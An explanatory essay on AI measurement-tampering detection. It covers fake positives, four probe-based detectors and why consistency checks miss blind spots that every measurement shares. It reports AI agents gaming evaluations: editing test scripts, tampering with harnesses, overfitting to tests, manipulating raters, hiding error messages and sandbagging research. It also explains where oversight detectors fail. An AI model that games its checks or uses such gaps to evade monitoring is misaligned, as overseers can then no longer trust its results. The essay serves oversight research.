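# Why consistency-based tampering detectors miss blind spots shared by all measurements

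## Genuine success, tampering and shared blind spots

Measurement tampering detection is a branch of AI safety research that deals with AI systems people train and judge by results. They often cannot see directly whether such a system did what they wanted, so they rely on indicators such as test suites, camera feeds, meters and evaluations by other AI models. A capable system may learn to make the indicators look good without doing the job. One family of detectors flags tampering when the indicators disagree with each other or with the internal state of a model that predicts them. These detectors miss failures in which every indicator works properly but all of them are wrong together.

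Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, print a two-line example. The task is to write a function `add` that returns the sum of its two arguments. Two tests check the work: `add(1, 1)` must equal 2, and `add(2, 2)` must equal 4. Here is the function:

```
def add(x, y):
    return 2 * x
```

The function ignores `y` but still passes both tests, because doubling a number is the same as adding it to itself. `add(1, 2)` returns 2 instead of 3. Nobody edited the tests or interfered with the machine that ran them, and both test results were accurate for the inputs tested. But both tests use equal arguments, and no such test can distinguish this function from a correct one.

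The example is an illustration, not a sample from the paper's data, where each function has five to ten tests. The data still include wrong functions that pass all their tests.

### Terms

Most of the vocabulary for such cases comes from the same paper. The outcome, y, is the fact the overseer cares about, such as whether the function is correct or the diamond is in the vault. A measurement, m_i, is an imperfect reading meant to indicate the outcome. In the paper, both are either yes or no. When every measurement is positive, the case is a real positive if the outcome occurred and a fake positive if it did not, whatever the cause. The doubling function is an example of a fake positive. Roger and colleagues avoid "true positive" and "false positive" because those terms describe a model's predictions, and no prediction is involved yet.

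Detectors learn from two datasets. The trusted set contains cases that people understand well enough to know that the measurements match the outcome, so m_i = y for every i. The untrusted set is broader and harder, and its measurements may differ from the outcome, but the overseer does not know in which cases. This split could arise if an AI first learns by imitating human demonstrations, which people can follow, and then learns by trial and error from rewards, which may make its behaviour hard to understand.

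For their function data, the researchers used length as a proxy for ease of understanding. They put functions of four lines or fewer in the trusted set and discarded any that were wrong but passed some of their tests. A detector's trusted data therefore contains no wrong function that passes even one test. The same rule would have excluded the doubling function.

A measurement predictor is a model trained to predict the measurements from a description of the situation and the actions taken. For the function data, the description is the problem statement, the tests and the code. Researchers hope that predicting the measurements well requires the model to work out whether the outcome occurred. They look for that intermediate result with a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes between input and output.

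Detectors are usually evaluated by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen real positive gets a higher score than a randomly chosen fake positive. For example, three real and two fake positives make six pairs, and a detector that orders five of them correctly has an AUROC of about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value well below 0.5 means that the detector tends to score fake positives higher than real ones. Calculating AUROC does not require choosing a threshold for raising an alarm. The calculation excludes every case with a negative measurement, since those cases do not look like successes.

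### How readings come out all positive

The obvious way to get positive readings is to succeed. A function that returns `x + y` passes both tests because it adds.

Another way is measurement tampering, which means interfering with measurements so that they no longer reflect what they normally do. Roger and colleagues built a dataset around a simulated vault, a Python list that initially contains a diamond. Three measurements check for the diamond: the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one of their fake positives, code replaces the shine reading with a function that always returns 5, the diamond's value, and the description with fixed text that mentions a diamond. A robber then removes the diamond, but the shine and description would be the same even if the vault were empty.

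The doubling function fits neither description. It exploits a shared blind spot, whether intentionally or by accident. A shared blind spot is a difference between good and bad outcomes that no measurement responds to, even when all of them work as designed.

Measurements with a shared blind spot still show what they normally show, whereas measurements that have been tampered with do not. The test `add(1, 1) == 2` normally shows whether the function returns 2 when given 1 and 1, and it still shows this correctly for the doubling function. The vault's description normally shows what is in the vault, but it no longer does after the robber's accomplice overwrites it. Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* distinguishes the two by cause, because with tampering a different mechanism from the usual one produces the good-looking readings.

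A model might write `2 * x` by mistake, or it might notice that the tests always use equal arguments and write the shortest thing that passes. The tests work equally well in both cases, so the model's motive doesn't settle whether it tampered with them. Roger and colleagues mention an AI that runs a power plant and, instead of generating electricity, either hacks the meters or just buys and sells power. Hacking the meters is tampering. But if the AI buys power and the overseer measures only how much electricity reaches customers and how much money comes in, the readings are accurate even though the plant stands idle. The overseer would need a meter on the generator to notice.

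An agent can also tamper with a measurement even when it does the task correctly. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents hard programming problems in a workspace where the agents could edit the test files. In one run, Google's Gemini modified the testing script before its final test run. The researchers counted this as reward hacking, the general term for earning a high reward by unintended means, but the submitted program was correct and also passed the original script. Fake positives and tampering are therefore different things, so a detector that finds only tampering will flag some real positives and pass some fake ones.

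*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) draws a similar but not identical distinction for coding agents. It separates false positives that arise passively, for instance because the tests cover too little, from reward hacking, in which the agent actively games the evaluation. An automated review of one Qwen model's runs found test tampering in 3.69% of them, tampering with the evaluation harness (the software that runs the tests) in 8.25%, and overfitting to the visible tests in 30%. Overfitting leaves the tests in working order, so it counts as use of a gap under the question about readings. The Qwen researchers list it among the behaviours open to hacking because they look at how the agent arrived at its code as well as at the test results.

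*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) offers a rule that would decide the `2 * x` case more directly. An AI judge labels each edit an agent makes to its code or tests. An edit counts as a hack if it changes the tests or adds code that recognises particular test inputs and returns stored answers. An ordinary implementation does not count, "even if wrong or incomplete". The doubling function has no branch for any particular input, so it would probably pass as an honest mistake. The rule is a sensible way to label conduct, but it doesn't establish whether the function adds.

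### The assumption that untampered measurements are enough

For the most part, work on tampering detection deliberately sets aside shared blind spots. In their glossary, Roger and colleagues limit measurement tampering to cases where the measurements are so robust that they cannot all fail together by chance, only through some "intention". They also hope that, in the kind of oversight they have in mind, the measurements will be clearly reliable as long as nobody tampers with them.

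Greenblatt (2023), who co-wrote the paper, stated the assumption more bluntly a few months later in *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*. He compares tampering detection with the broader problem of training a strong AI well when its supervisor understands the situation less well than the AI does. A weak supervisor can go wrong in many ways, but tampering detection deals only with cases where somebody corrupts evidence that would otherwise have been enough to understand the situation. Greenblatt argues that because the measurements are sufficient without tampering, there is no need to worry about benign mistakes.

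The idea predates the benchmarks. In 2022 Paul Christiano wrote about a robber and a diamond in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (ELK, or eliciting latent knowledge, is the problem of getting an AI to reveal what it knows). Christiano suggests that if the diamond keeps appearing on camera for the normal reason, it seems plausible to define whatever the robber did as "not stealing the diamond". This is easy to accept for a camera, because the diamond normally appears in the picture because it is there. But the test `add(1, 1) == 2` normally passes because the function returned 2, which is a much weaker claim than "the function adds".

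Restricting the problem to tampering helps because a clumsy attempt may leave the measurements in conflict with each other, and a detector can learn from that conflict. Honest mistakes have no such common signature, so Greenblatt has a reason to expect more progress on tampering than on supervisor error in general.

The doubling function does not meet the glossary's condition, because no intention was involved when two tests failed to catch it. Still, Roger and colleagues use it to illustrate a fake positive, and in an appendix they describe fake positives as "cases with tampering". They acknowledge that conflicting test results in the function data are not strong evidence of tampering, because innocently incorrect solutions produce them too, and they count this against the dataset's realism. But they also call it the only one of their four datasets that comes close to a problem practitioners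 were likely to face soon, so the assumption is weakest in the setting nearest to ordinary practice.

The same kind of gap has appeared with real coding agents. Gabor and colleagues held back a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to a maximum of ten, and showed the agents the rest. In three cases Anthropic's Claude Code, running the Sonnet 4 model, wrote a solution that passed both the visible and the hidden tests without solving the problem in general. The researchers attributed this to a poor spread of test cases. The hidden tests came from the same pool as the visible ones, so it is not very surprising that they shared the same gap. Three cases out of 145 problems is few, and the model is now old, but they show that untampered tests can fail together outside a textbook example. The researchers place such solutions in a grey area, misaligned but not blatant reward hacking.

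### The dispute over the boundary

The line between tampering and everything else may not be firm enough to build on. Roger and colleagues concede in their glossary that whether an act counts as specification gaming or reward tampering depends on how one writes down the reward. If the reward is "+1 if a diamond appears to be in the vault", an AI that fakes the appearance has satisfied the rule as written, which is specification gaming, the exploitation of a badly stated goal. The same act is reward tampering if the reward is "+1 if a diamond is in the vault", because the AI has corrupted the inputs from which the reward is computed. If measurement tampering can be a case of specification gaming, what sets it apart from the other cases, and in what sense were the measurements robust? *AI Finds A Way* (2026) has a similar difficulty in dividing reward hacking into flawed reward signals and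 under-constrained environments, and calls that boundary "necessarily fuzzy" because the reward and the constraints specify the task jointly.

This is partly a question of how to classify the overwritten shine reading. The reading no longer depends on what is in the vault, whatever we call it and under either wording of the reward.

The vault example also contains a more difficult case. After the robbery, a rock as hard as a diamond remains in the vault. Roger and colleagues say that the rock "tampers with the hardness measurement", but the reading is accurate, because the hardest thing in the vault has a hardness of 5. If the measurement normally reports the greatest hardness in the vault, it is working normally. If it normally reports the presence of a diamond, the reading is false. The question about readings therefore has a definite answer only once someone specifies what a measurement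 normally reports, and the natural choice is the immediate quantity, here hardness. By that standard, the rock is a decoy that exploits a gap in one measurement, while the same fake positive also involves tampering with the other two. A single object that matched a diamond in shine, hardness and name would produce a fake positive on all three measurements without tampering with any of them.

Greenblatt grants that the authors have found no precise definition that would settle whether a given dataset has the structure of measurement tampering. One commenter under the post described an AI that earns its reward from user ratings and drifts into manipulating the users. Being pleasant and persuasive can turn gradually into manipulation, with no obvious point at which the ratings stop measuring what they normally measure. Another commenter doubted that there is usually a clear line between desired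 and undesired behaviour, and added that training would give the AI a reason to avoid developing one. However, this commenter thought the problem was modest wherever humans can oversee the work effectively. A further comment said that telling valid gains in a score from invalid ones is a value judgement, which language models might make moderately well.

Fabien Roger's reply in that discussion starts with a scheme in which an AI takes thousands of actions and human raters get a report of the actions and all their consequences for the codebase, the bank account, the user reviews, and the materials moving in and out of the factory. Their rating becomes the reward, which a tampering detector lowers if the AI interfered with any part of the process, whether the report, the way information gets into it, or the rater's own feelings about it. Roger accepts that some actions fall in a grey area between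 tampering and ordinary behaviour. But Roger thinks raters with enough budget to analyse so many measurements would give "non-catastrophic rewards" as long as the measurements still described what they usually describe.

This claim is weaker than sufficiency and easier to defend. It allows the doubling function to be rewarded, as long as nothing disastrous is. That seems plausible for a factory, since a sizeable disaster is likely to show up in the deliveries, the accounts or the complaints. It depends much more on the variety of the measurements than on their number, since `2 * x` would pass ten thousand tests with equal arguments as readily as two. For some work, the right measurements may not exist. Roger and colleagues give the example of AI systems doing alignment research, where humans may be able to recognise good work only after someone has found a full solution. An AI could then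 avoid producing good research without tampering with any measurements, so even a perfect tampering detector would not flag it.

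## How detectors turn disagreement into evidence of tampering

### Comparing sensors in pairs

Engineers have long worked on a simpler version of this problem. A vehicle often carries several sensors that measure the same quantity, and if two give very different values, at least one must be wrong. *Security of Cyber-Physical Systems in the Presence of Transient Sensor Faults* (Park, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) presents an attack detector based on this fact. The detector was tested on an unmanned ground vehicle that gets its speed from a GPS unit and from two encoders, which track the rotation of the left and right wheels.

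Each sensor i has an error bound ε_i. If the true speed is θ and the sensor reads y_i, the reading is faulty when |y_i − θ| > ε_i. Nobody knows θ while the vehicle is moving, so the detector can't check this directly. But if two readings are both within their bounds, they can't be further apart than the two bounds added together:

```
|y_i − y_j|  ≤  |y_i − θ| + |θ − y_j|  ≤  ε_i + ε_j
```

A larger gap proves that at least one of the two readings is faulty, although it doesn't show which.

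One faulty reading is poor evidence of an attack. A GPS unit can lose its signal in a tunnel, and an encoder reads too high when the tyre slips. Park and colleagues therefore allow each sensor up to e_i faulty readings in any window of w_i readings. Two sensors within their limits can have at most e_i + e_j faulty readings between them, and each mismatch means that at least one of the two readings is faulty. If there are more than e_i + e_j mismatches, at least one sensor has exceeded its limit and the detector reports an attack.

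For windows of 50 readings, or five seconds, the researchers gave the left encoder a bound of 0.195 metres per second and an allowance of 11 faults, and the GPS unit a bound of 0.19 metres per second and an allowance of 9 faults. The alarm therefore goes off when these two sensors differ by more than 0.385 metres per second in at least 21 of the 50 readings. Identifying the attacked sensor requires a further assumption about how many sensors an attacker can control. If the attacker can control at most one, then a sensor that persistently conflicts with both of the others must be the attacked one.

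The inference works in only one direction, because agreement doesn't prove that the readings are right. Park, Ivanov and colleagues noted in *Sensor Attack Detection in the Presence of Transient Faults*, an earlier version of the work, that the method raises no false alarms if the fault allowances are correct but can miss attacks. With 50-reading windows, the detector caught a constant error of 0.8 metres per second in every test and random errors of up to that size in 93.3% of tests. It caught none of the attacks by a simulated adversary who knew the other sensors' readings and chose false values to cause as much uncertainty as possible while staying hidden. In simulations with 15 sensors, seven of them under attack, some versions of the detector caught this adversary, which Park and colleagues think is probably because more sensors give an attacker more pairs to keep consistent.

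### Traces of failed tampering

The vault's shine reading, hardness reading and description are all meant to indicate the same outcome, y, which can't be both yes and no. No error bound relates them to each other directly, but a mix of positive and negative readings still proves that at least one measurement doesn't match the outcome. This is the same argument as for the sensors, with error bounds of zero.

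Proof of tampering from disagreeing measurements is of little use on its own, because an overseer who rewards only all-positive measurements would not reward a mixed case anyway. The dangerous cases are those where every measurement is positive, and comparing the measurements reveals nothing. Detectors for AI systems therefore train on the mixed cases to learn what tampering looks like inside a model, then look for the same thing in cases where the measurements agree.

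Roger and colleagues give the example of two cameras watching a vault that holds a diamond. If an AI hacks only one camera, the two recordings conflict. If it hacks both badly, the footage looks fake. But if an honest attempt to protect the diamond fails, both cameras show an empty vault. Tampering could therefore easily have left traces, even when it happens to leave none. The researchers concede that if the tampering succeeded entirely, "we'd see no trace of an issue".

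A detector that relies on this argument needs information about what could have happened as well as what did. Nobody can rerun the robbery with a robber who hacks only one camera, but a model that has learned to predict the measurements may hold this information. To predict them well across many cases, it may need to represent the two camera hacks as separate events, either of which might not have happened.

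This is more a hope than a result. Roger and colleagues are unsure how best to use the idea, or even whether the notion of traces that could plausibly have appeared is fully coherent. Some kinds of tampering might leave no evidence even when they fail. Tampering by outsiders is another problem. Suppose a hacker attacks the cameras and the AI fights off the attack, so the diamond is safe and the footage is genuine. Traces could easily have appeared in this case too, so a successful defence is hard to tell from a successful attack.

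The argument also applies only when the measurements contain more than one yes-or-no answer, since a single answer has nothing to conflict with. One video recording is enough, because its details can conflict with each other.

How well the two-camera argument fits depends on how honest work fails. In the vault, honest failure makes all the readings negative together, so mixed readings are good evidence of interference. In the function data, ordinary bugs are enough to explain the mixed readings, which make up 45% of the untrusted cases. A detector trained on those cases learns about bugs, which may still be useful, but the argument gives no reason to expect it to work.

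### Probing for evidence of tampering

The method that follows most directly from the argument starts with a measurement predictor. Roger and colleagues train a pretrained language model on the trusted set T and the untrusted set U together, to predict each reading and also whether all of them are positive:

```
minimise   E over T ∪ U  [ BCE(M_0(x), all m_i = 1)  +  Σ_i BCE(M_i(x), m_i) ]
```

Here x is the input text, E is an average over cases, M_i(x) is the predicted probability that reading i is positive, and M_0(x) is the predicted probability that all readings are positive. BCE is binary cross-entropy, a standard penalty for inaccurate predictions. If the model gives probability p to "yes", the penalty is −log p when the answer is yes and −log(1 − p) when it is no. For p = 0.9, the penalty is about 0.1 if the answer is yes and 2.3 if it is no.

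The predictor by itself works as a crude detector. It may assign a lower probability to all the readings being positive when this depends on several tricks succeeding, in which case fake positives get lower scores than real ones. But training rewards the predictor for correctly predicting successful tricks, so this difference should disappear as the predictor improves.

Next, the researchers freeze the predictor's weights and train a new linear probe on its activations at the last position in the text, the place where it predicts whether all readings are positive. The probe computes a weighted sum of the activations and turns it into a probability. Its training data are the whole trusted set and the untrusted cases with mixed readings, written U_mixed here:

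```
minimise over φ   E over T ∪ U_mixed  [ BCE(M_φ(x), z(m)) ]

z(m) = 1 if all the readings are equal, 0 if they are mixed
```

φ stands for the probe's weights, the only numbers that change. Trusted cases all get the label 1, whether the diamond is there or not, because their readings always agree. The mixed cases all get 0. Untrusted cases whose readings agree play no part in training, since the researchers can't tell which of them involve tampering.

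The vault data contains 5,000 trusted cases and 3,000 mixed ones, in which the readings disagree. Three yes-or-no readings have eight possible combinations, six of them mixed, and the data includes about 500 cases of each mixed combination.

After training, the probe scores the untrusted cases where every reading is positive. A high score means the case resembles the trusted ones, and a low score means it resembles those with conflicting readings. The probe needs only the text, so an overseer could also use it to score an action before anyone carries it out.

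Suppose the predictor tracks three clues in the vault: whether something has faked the shine, the hardness or the description. Trusted cases have none. In a mixed case, the protector's code might have overwritten only the shine reading, which leaves one clue. A linear probe can separate the two groups by subtracting the same amount from the score for each clue. Even if the training data has no labelled examples with all three readings faked, a fake positive of that kind loses three times as much as this mixed case and scores lower than anything in the training data. A real positive has no clues, so it keeps its high score.

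This approach depends on tampering that can affect some measurements without affecting others. Roger and colleagues say they are more confident about handling tampering that acts on each measurement separately than about tampering that is diffuse or affects all the measurements at once. If a single action fakes all the measurements, there may be no partial tampering for a probe to learn from.

The probe can also reach a low loss by learning a difference between the trusted and untrusted sets that is unrelated to tampering, because every case labelled 1 comes from the trusted set and every case labelled 0 from the untrusted set. In the function data, for example, length separates the two sets. A probe that measured length would do well in training but could not tell real positives from fake ones in the untrusted set, because both are long.

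One remedy is to add untrusted cases whose readings are all negative and label them consistent, so that the group labelled 1 no longer contains only easy cases. In the vault, this worked about as well as the original method, but it did not work in the generated stories, a dataset in which an AI describes its plan to reach a profit target and an auditor checks the result in three ways. Adding the untrusted all-positive cases did not work either, because they include fake positives, which would be mislabelled.

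A detector can also wrongly learn to predict whether the overseer would find evidence of tampering. The overseer would find evidence in mixed cases and none in trusted cases, so this prediction fits the training labels perfectly. It fails when tampering succeeds completely, because the overseer then finds nothing, and these are the cases where the detector is needed. Roger and colleagues deliberately made the probe fail this way by adding a passage to each story stating whether the auditor's checks would conflict and whether there would be evidence of tampering. Training the entire model from scratch to predict evidence of tampering worked much better on the same stories, presumably because the model had not already learned, from predicting measurements, to track whether evidence would turn up.

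In practice, examples for training the probe may also become scarce. An AI trained to earn rewards has an incentive to avoid mixed readings, so over time it may produce many real successes and cases of complete tampering but few cases of partial tampering. Roger and colleagues suggest that people could write examples of partial tampering, even if faking all the measurements at once is too hard for them. Another option is to train a copy of the AI with a weaker penalty for inconsistent readings and collect its attempts in a safer environment. With either method, the artificial examples would have to resemble the real AI's tampering closely enough for the probe to work on both.

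### Exclusion fine-tuning

Exclusion fine-tuning comes from a different observation about agreement. In an honest case the readings agree because a single fact, the diamond's presence, drives all of them, whereas a forger has to reproduce the agreement by other means. Roger and colleagues assume that the predictor reflects this, with one internal variable for the outcome and separate clues about tampering with each measurement. They then continue to train the whole model in a way meant to cut the link between the clues and the prediction that all readings are positive. In outline, the loss is:

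```
E over A  [ BCE(M_0(x), all m_i = 1) ]   +   E over T ∪ U  [ Σ_i BCE(M_i(x), m_i) ]
```

The individual predictions train on all the data, so tampering clues are still useful for them. The overall prediction M_0 trains only on a restricted set A, which contains no untrusted case with all readings positive. Training therefore never rewards M_0 for using tampering clues to answer "yes", and the hope is that it will rely on the outcome variable alone. The paper defines A inconsistently. In one sentence, A excludes the untrusted negatives, which would defeat the purpose. In the appendix that explains the method, it excludes the untrusted positives, and in the implementation it excludes all untrusted cases.

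The assumption is demanding. If the predictor works out M_0 by checking whether all its individual predictions are positive, there is no direct link from the outcome to preserve, and the method fails. The researchers also doubt their own explanation of why the method succeeded in the vault, because it worked about equally well when they left out the untrusted positives altogether and skipped the extra training on individual readings that was supposed to keep the clues in place.

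### Dirtiness probing

Dirtiness probing needs no mixed cases. It trains a probe on the frozen predictor to separate trusted positives, T⁺, from untrusted positives, U⁺, which include both real and fake ones:

```
minimise over φ   E over T⁺ ∪ U⁺  [ BCE(M_φ(x), 1 if x is in T, otherwise 0) ]
```

All the untrusted positives get the same label, so the probe isn't trained on which ones are fake. The method assumes that fake positives differ more from the trusted cases than real ones do, so the probe will classify them as untrusted with more confidence. Roger and colleagues leave out negative cases because those are unusual for reasons unrelated to tampering. They also suspect that it is important to probe at the position where the model predicts the overall result, since the activations there should mostly reflect anomalies relevant to the readings. But a real success achieved in an unfamiliar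 way may look more unusual than a simple trick, and the probe would then rank the real success as the more likely fake.

### Probing after concept erasure

Probing after concept erasure, or PACE, tries to stop a probe from learning "all the readings are positive" when it should learn "the outcome occurred". The two are identical in the trusted set, so training there can't separate them. Roger and colleagues first find the direction in the activations that distinguishes untrusted cases with all readings positive from the other untrusted cases. They remove that direction and train a probe on what is left, using only the trusted set:

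```
d    = average activation over U⁺  −  average activation over U⁻
n    = d / ‖d‖
π(z) = z − ⟨z, n⟩ n
```

The last line subtracts from an activation vector z its component along d. PACE assumes that the predictor represents the outcome separately enough for some trace of it to remain after this subtraction.

A two-coordinate example makes the assumption clearer. Let the first coordinate record whether all readings are positive and the second whether the outcome occurred. Real positives are at (1, 1), fake positives at (1, 0) and negatives at (0, 0). If 80% of the untrusted positives are real, as in the vault's training data, d is (1, 0.8). Removing the component along d leaves only the position along the perpendicular direction, where real positives are at about 0.16, negatives at 0 and fake positives at −0.62. A probe trained on trusted cases learns to score higher positions higher, so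 it ranks the fake positives lowest.

The probe can learn only from the gap between 0 and 0.16, which shrinks as fake positives become rarer. This may help explain why PACE beat the other probes in the vault when there were many fake positives relative to real ones. If the model had no separate coordinate for the outcome, the subtraction would leave the probe nothing to learn from.

### What each method needs

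Of these four methods, only the tampering probe and exclusion fine-tuning use the fact that there are several measurements. Roger and colleagues describe the tampering probe as the only "probing-based" technique that does so, since exclusion fine-tuning retrains the model instead. They link the tampering probe to the traces of failed tampering, and they link exclusion fine-tuning to the common cause behind honest agreement, but they add that neither method exploits its idea robustly.

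Dirtiness probing and PACE use each case's readings only to check whether they were all positive. They benefit from the separate measurements indirectly, through the predictor, which learned from each reading. PACE still looks for a kind of disagreement, between all-positive readings and an internal variable that indicates failure. Dirtiness probing looks for oddness, and any disagreement it detects is between a case and the trusted cases.

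| Method | What it trains on | What it needs in order to work |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering probe | The trusted set against untrusted cases with mixed readings | Mixed cases that share internal traces with complete tampering |
| Exclusion fine-tuning | All cases for the individual predictions, a restricted set for the overall one | A shared internal variable for the outcome that feeds the overall prediction directly |
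| Dirtiness probing | Trusted positives against untrusted positives | Visible oddness: fake positives that look stranger than real ones in the activations |
| PACE | The trusted set, after removing the direction for "all readings positive" | A shared internal variable for the outcome that survives the removal |

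## Why a shared gap leaves nothing to disagree about

No detector that works from readings alone can find a shared blind spot, and the proof takes one line. Let the state s be everything that happened in a case, and let m(s) be the full list of readings it produces. A shared blind spot is a pair of states with different outcomes and the same readings:

```
y(s) ≠ y(s')    but    m(s) = m(s')
```

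A detector D turns a list of readings into a verdict. The lists m(s) and m(s') are identical, so D gives the same verdict on both. The proof does not depend on how D works, so it covers a rule that compares sensors in pairs, a neural network of any size, and a program with unlimited computing time. If D makes random choices, it raises the alarm with the same probability in both states.

For both the doubling function and `x + y`, m(s) is "pass, pass". If most functions that pass are correct, a detector that gets only these two results could still be right most of the time by always answering "correct". But it would have to give every wrong function that passes the same score as every right one, so its AUROC would be 0.5 (counting ties as half).

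Tests of code always leave some gap like this if the function accepts more inputs than anybody tests. If someone changes a correct function's answer for a single untested input, the function is wrong but still passes every test. The proof doesn't establish how often an AI will actually land in such a gap, which is an empirical question.

### Noisy readings

Real meters fluctuate, so the same state can produce different readings on different days. The argument still holds if we replace "the same readings" with "the same probability for every possible list of readings".

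Statisticians measure how far apart two probability distributions are by their total variation distance (TV), the largest difference between the probabilities that the two give to any single event. Bates and Tecchio (2024), in *6.S951 Modern Mathematical Statistics Fall 2024*, a set of lecture notes, prove that this distance limits every possible test:

```
smallest possible (false alarm rate + miss rate)  =  1 − TV(P, P')
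```

P is the distribution of readings in the good state and P' is the distribution in the bad state. If the distance between them is 1, the two states never produce the same readings and a perfect test exists. If the distance is 0, any test's false alarm rate and miss rate add up to at least 1. An alarm that ignores the readings and goes off at random 30% of the time already achieves a total of 1, with a false alarm rate of 30% and a miss rate of 70%.

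The gap is partial between these extremes. Suppose the readings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit, and a bad outcome shifts the average. Bates and Tecchio calculate a distance of about 0.87 for a shift of three units, 0.38 for one unit and 0.04 for a tenth of a unit. A single reading is nearly useless for detecting the smallest of these shifts. Averaging 900 independent readings makes it as easy to see as a three-unit shift in one reading, but no amount of repetition helps if the shift is exactly zero.

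The condition applies to all the readings together. Two gauges might each read "high" half the time in both states, but agree always in the good state and only half the time in the bad one. Comparing the gauges then gives information about the state that neither gives alone. Consistency-based detectors use such differences in agreement, so a blind spot that defeats them must also keep the pattern of agreement the same in both states.

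An overseer also has to distinguish many ways of succeeding from many ways of failing. In *A complete characterization of testable hypotheses*, Larsson, Ruf and Ramdas (2026) work out when a test exists with a higher detection rate in the worst bad state than its false alarm rate in the worst good state. Roughly, every mixture of good states must differ by some margin from every mixture of bad ones.

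Suppose an honest power plant always delivers 90 megawatts if it has an old turbine and always 110 if it has a new one, while a plant that secretly buys its power delivers 90 or 110 at random each day. No single honest plant varies like this, but on any one day, a half-and-half mixture of old and new honest plants produces the same distribution of readings. A single day's reading is therefore useless to a detector that must treat both kinds of honest plant fairly. Two days' readings would help, because only the plant that buys power ever changes its output. Larsson and colleagues mention a similar case in which one observation is worthless and two are enough.

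### The idle power plant

The power plant that buys its electricity makes a good worked example. Let the state be (g, b), where g is the power the plant generates and b the power it buys, both in megawatts. The overseer wants g to be 100. Three accurate meters sit on the line that delivers power to customers, and each measures whatever flows through it, which is g + b. The measurement matrix H has one row for each meter and one column for each part of the state:

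```
      | 1  1 |
H  =  | 1  1 |          H (g, b)  =  (g + b, g + b, g + b)
      | 1  1 |

H (100, 0)  =  (100, 100, 100)      the plant generates everything
H (0, 100)  =  (100, 100, 100)      the plant buys everything
H (1, −1)   =  (0, 0, 0)
```

The last line explains the two above it. The kernel of H is the set of vectors that H maps to zero, which here are the multiples of (1, −1). The honest and idle states differ by 100 × (1, −1), so they give the same readings, as does any other split of the 100 megawatts, such as (60, 40). A fourth meter on the same line would add another row of ones to H without changing the kernel.

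A hacked meter is different. Suppose the plant delivers nothing and someone makes the first meter show 100. The readings are 100, 0 and 0, which no values of g and b can produce, because H always gives three equal numbers. A simple consistency check subtracts the average of the three readings from each one and looks at what is left:

| What happened | (g, b) | Readings | What is left |
|---|---|---|---|
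| The plant generates power | (100, 0) | 100, 100, 100 | 0, 0, 0 |
| The plant buys power | (0, 100) | 100, 100, 100 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Nothing delivered, one meter hacked | (0, 0) | 100, 0, 0 | 66.7, −33.3, −33.3 |
| Nothing delivered, all three hacked | (0, 0) | 100, 100, 100 | 0, 0, 0 |

Complete tampering and the shared blind spot look the same in the readings, although the meters are wrong only in the first case. But an attempt to hack all three meters may leave them disagreeing, as in the third row, whereas they agree perfectly when a plant buys only part of its power.

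Roger and colleagues mention the plant while describing a scheme that gives the overseer robust and redundant measurements of every consequence that could help in judging the AI. Those measurements would presumably include the plant's electricity bills, so the example doesn't refute the scheme. But the scheme requires coverage as well as redundancy, and three meters on one line provide only redundancy.

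The doubling function has the same kernel. A function of the form a·x + b·y can be written as (a, b), so the correct function is (1, 1) and the doubling function is (2, 0). The test `add(1, 1)` measures a + b, and `add(2, 2)` measures 2a + 2b. The difference between the two functions is (1, −1), which both tests map to zero.

### Unobservable states

Engineers who monitor power grids check for this problem before trusting their estimates, and call a system observable if its measurements determine its state. *Graph approach for observability analysis in power system dynamic state estimation* (Kandivalasa and Netto, 2025) gives the standard definition: two states are indistinguishable if they produce identical outputs over a period of time whatever inputs the system receives, and a system is observable at a state if no other state is indistinguishable from it.

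When the readings are a matrix H times the state, the check is easy. *Gradient-Based Multi-Area Distribution System State Estimation* (2019) calls a network fully observable if H has full column rank, meaning its kernel contains only zero. Otherwise, the rank of H divided by the number of unknowns gives the observable share of the state. For the power plant, the rank is one and there are two unknowns, so the share is 50%, and it stays at 50% even with three thousand meters on the delivery line.

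*JuliaGrid* (2025), an open-source software package, runs a check of this kind before it estimates anything. *Observability Analysis for Large-Scale Power Systems Using Factor Graphs* (2019) explains that when there are too few measurements, engineers usually divide the grid into "observable islands", the parts whose flows can be determined from the available readings. They then know which parts of the grid the readings don't cover.

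A well-chosen measurement can provide information about variables it doesn't measure directly. Kandivalasa and Netto describe a system with four variables in which tracking one over time is generally enough to tell nearby states apart. Its rate of change reveals a second variable, whose rate of change reveals a third, and so on. One of the other variables is unaffected by the rest, so tracking it reveals nothing about them.

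The overseer of an AI system can rarely run such a check, because it requires listing everything that might vary and how each reading would respond. For functions of the form a·x + b·y, adding the test `add(1, 2)` would give full rank and close the gap. But an AI can write any program, including one that stores the answers to all three tests, and the rank calculation covers only functions of that form.

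Similar algebra limits what an AI can learn from human feedback. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study people who compare two runs of an AI assistant but see only part of each, such as a log. Let G list how good each possible run is, and let B list how likely the person thinks each run is, given each set of observations. The person's preferences then depend only on the product B·G. If two candidates for G differ by a vector in the kernel of B, every comparison is the same under both. Lang and colleagues prove that some ambiguity about G can therefore remain even with unlimited comparisons and exact knowledge of B, and that no learning algorithm can remove it without further assumptions.

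In one of their examples, the assistant installs CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics chips, and can add a command that discards error messages. A successful installation leaves the same log with or without the command, so the feedback can't show how much the person would mind its use. The researchers simulated a learner with an exact model of what the person could see. It found the best behaviour in three of four settings, while ordinary training had failed in all four. In the other setting it still hid the errors, which the researchers attribute to the remaining ambiguity. They also attribute one of the three successes to luck, since the feedback didn't determine the best behaviour there either.

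*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves a related theorem that the scores from a panel of AI judges alone can't identify an error common to all the judges.

### Gaps that measurements share in part

The plant's three meters all have exactly the same gap. More often, measurements share some failures but not others. Reliability engineers face the same problem with backup equipment. A third pump adds little safety if one bad batch of seals can disable all three.

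Their simplest model for this is the beta-factor model. According to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), it is still the default in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers safety-related electronic systems. The model splits the failure probability Q of each component into two parts:

```
Q  =  (1 − β) Q  +  β Q
```

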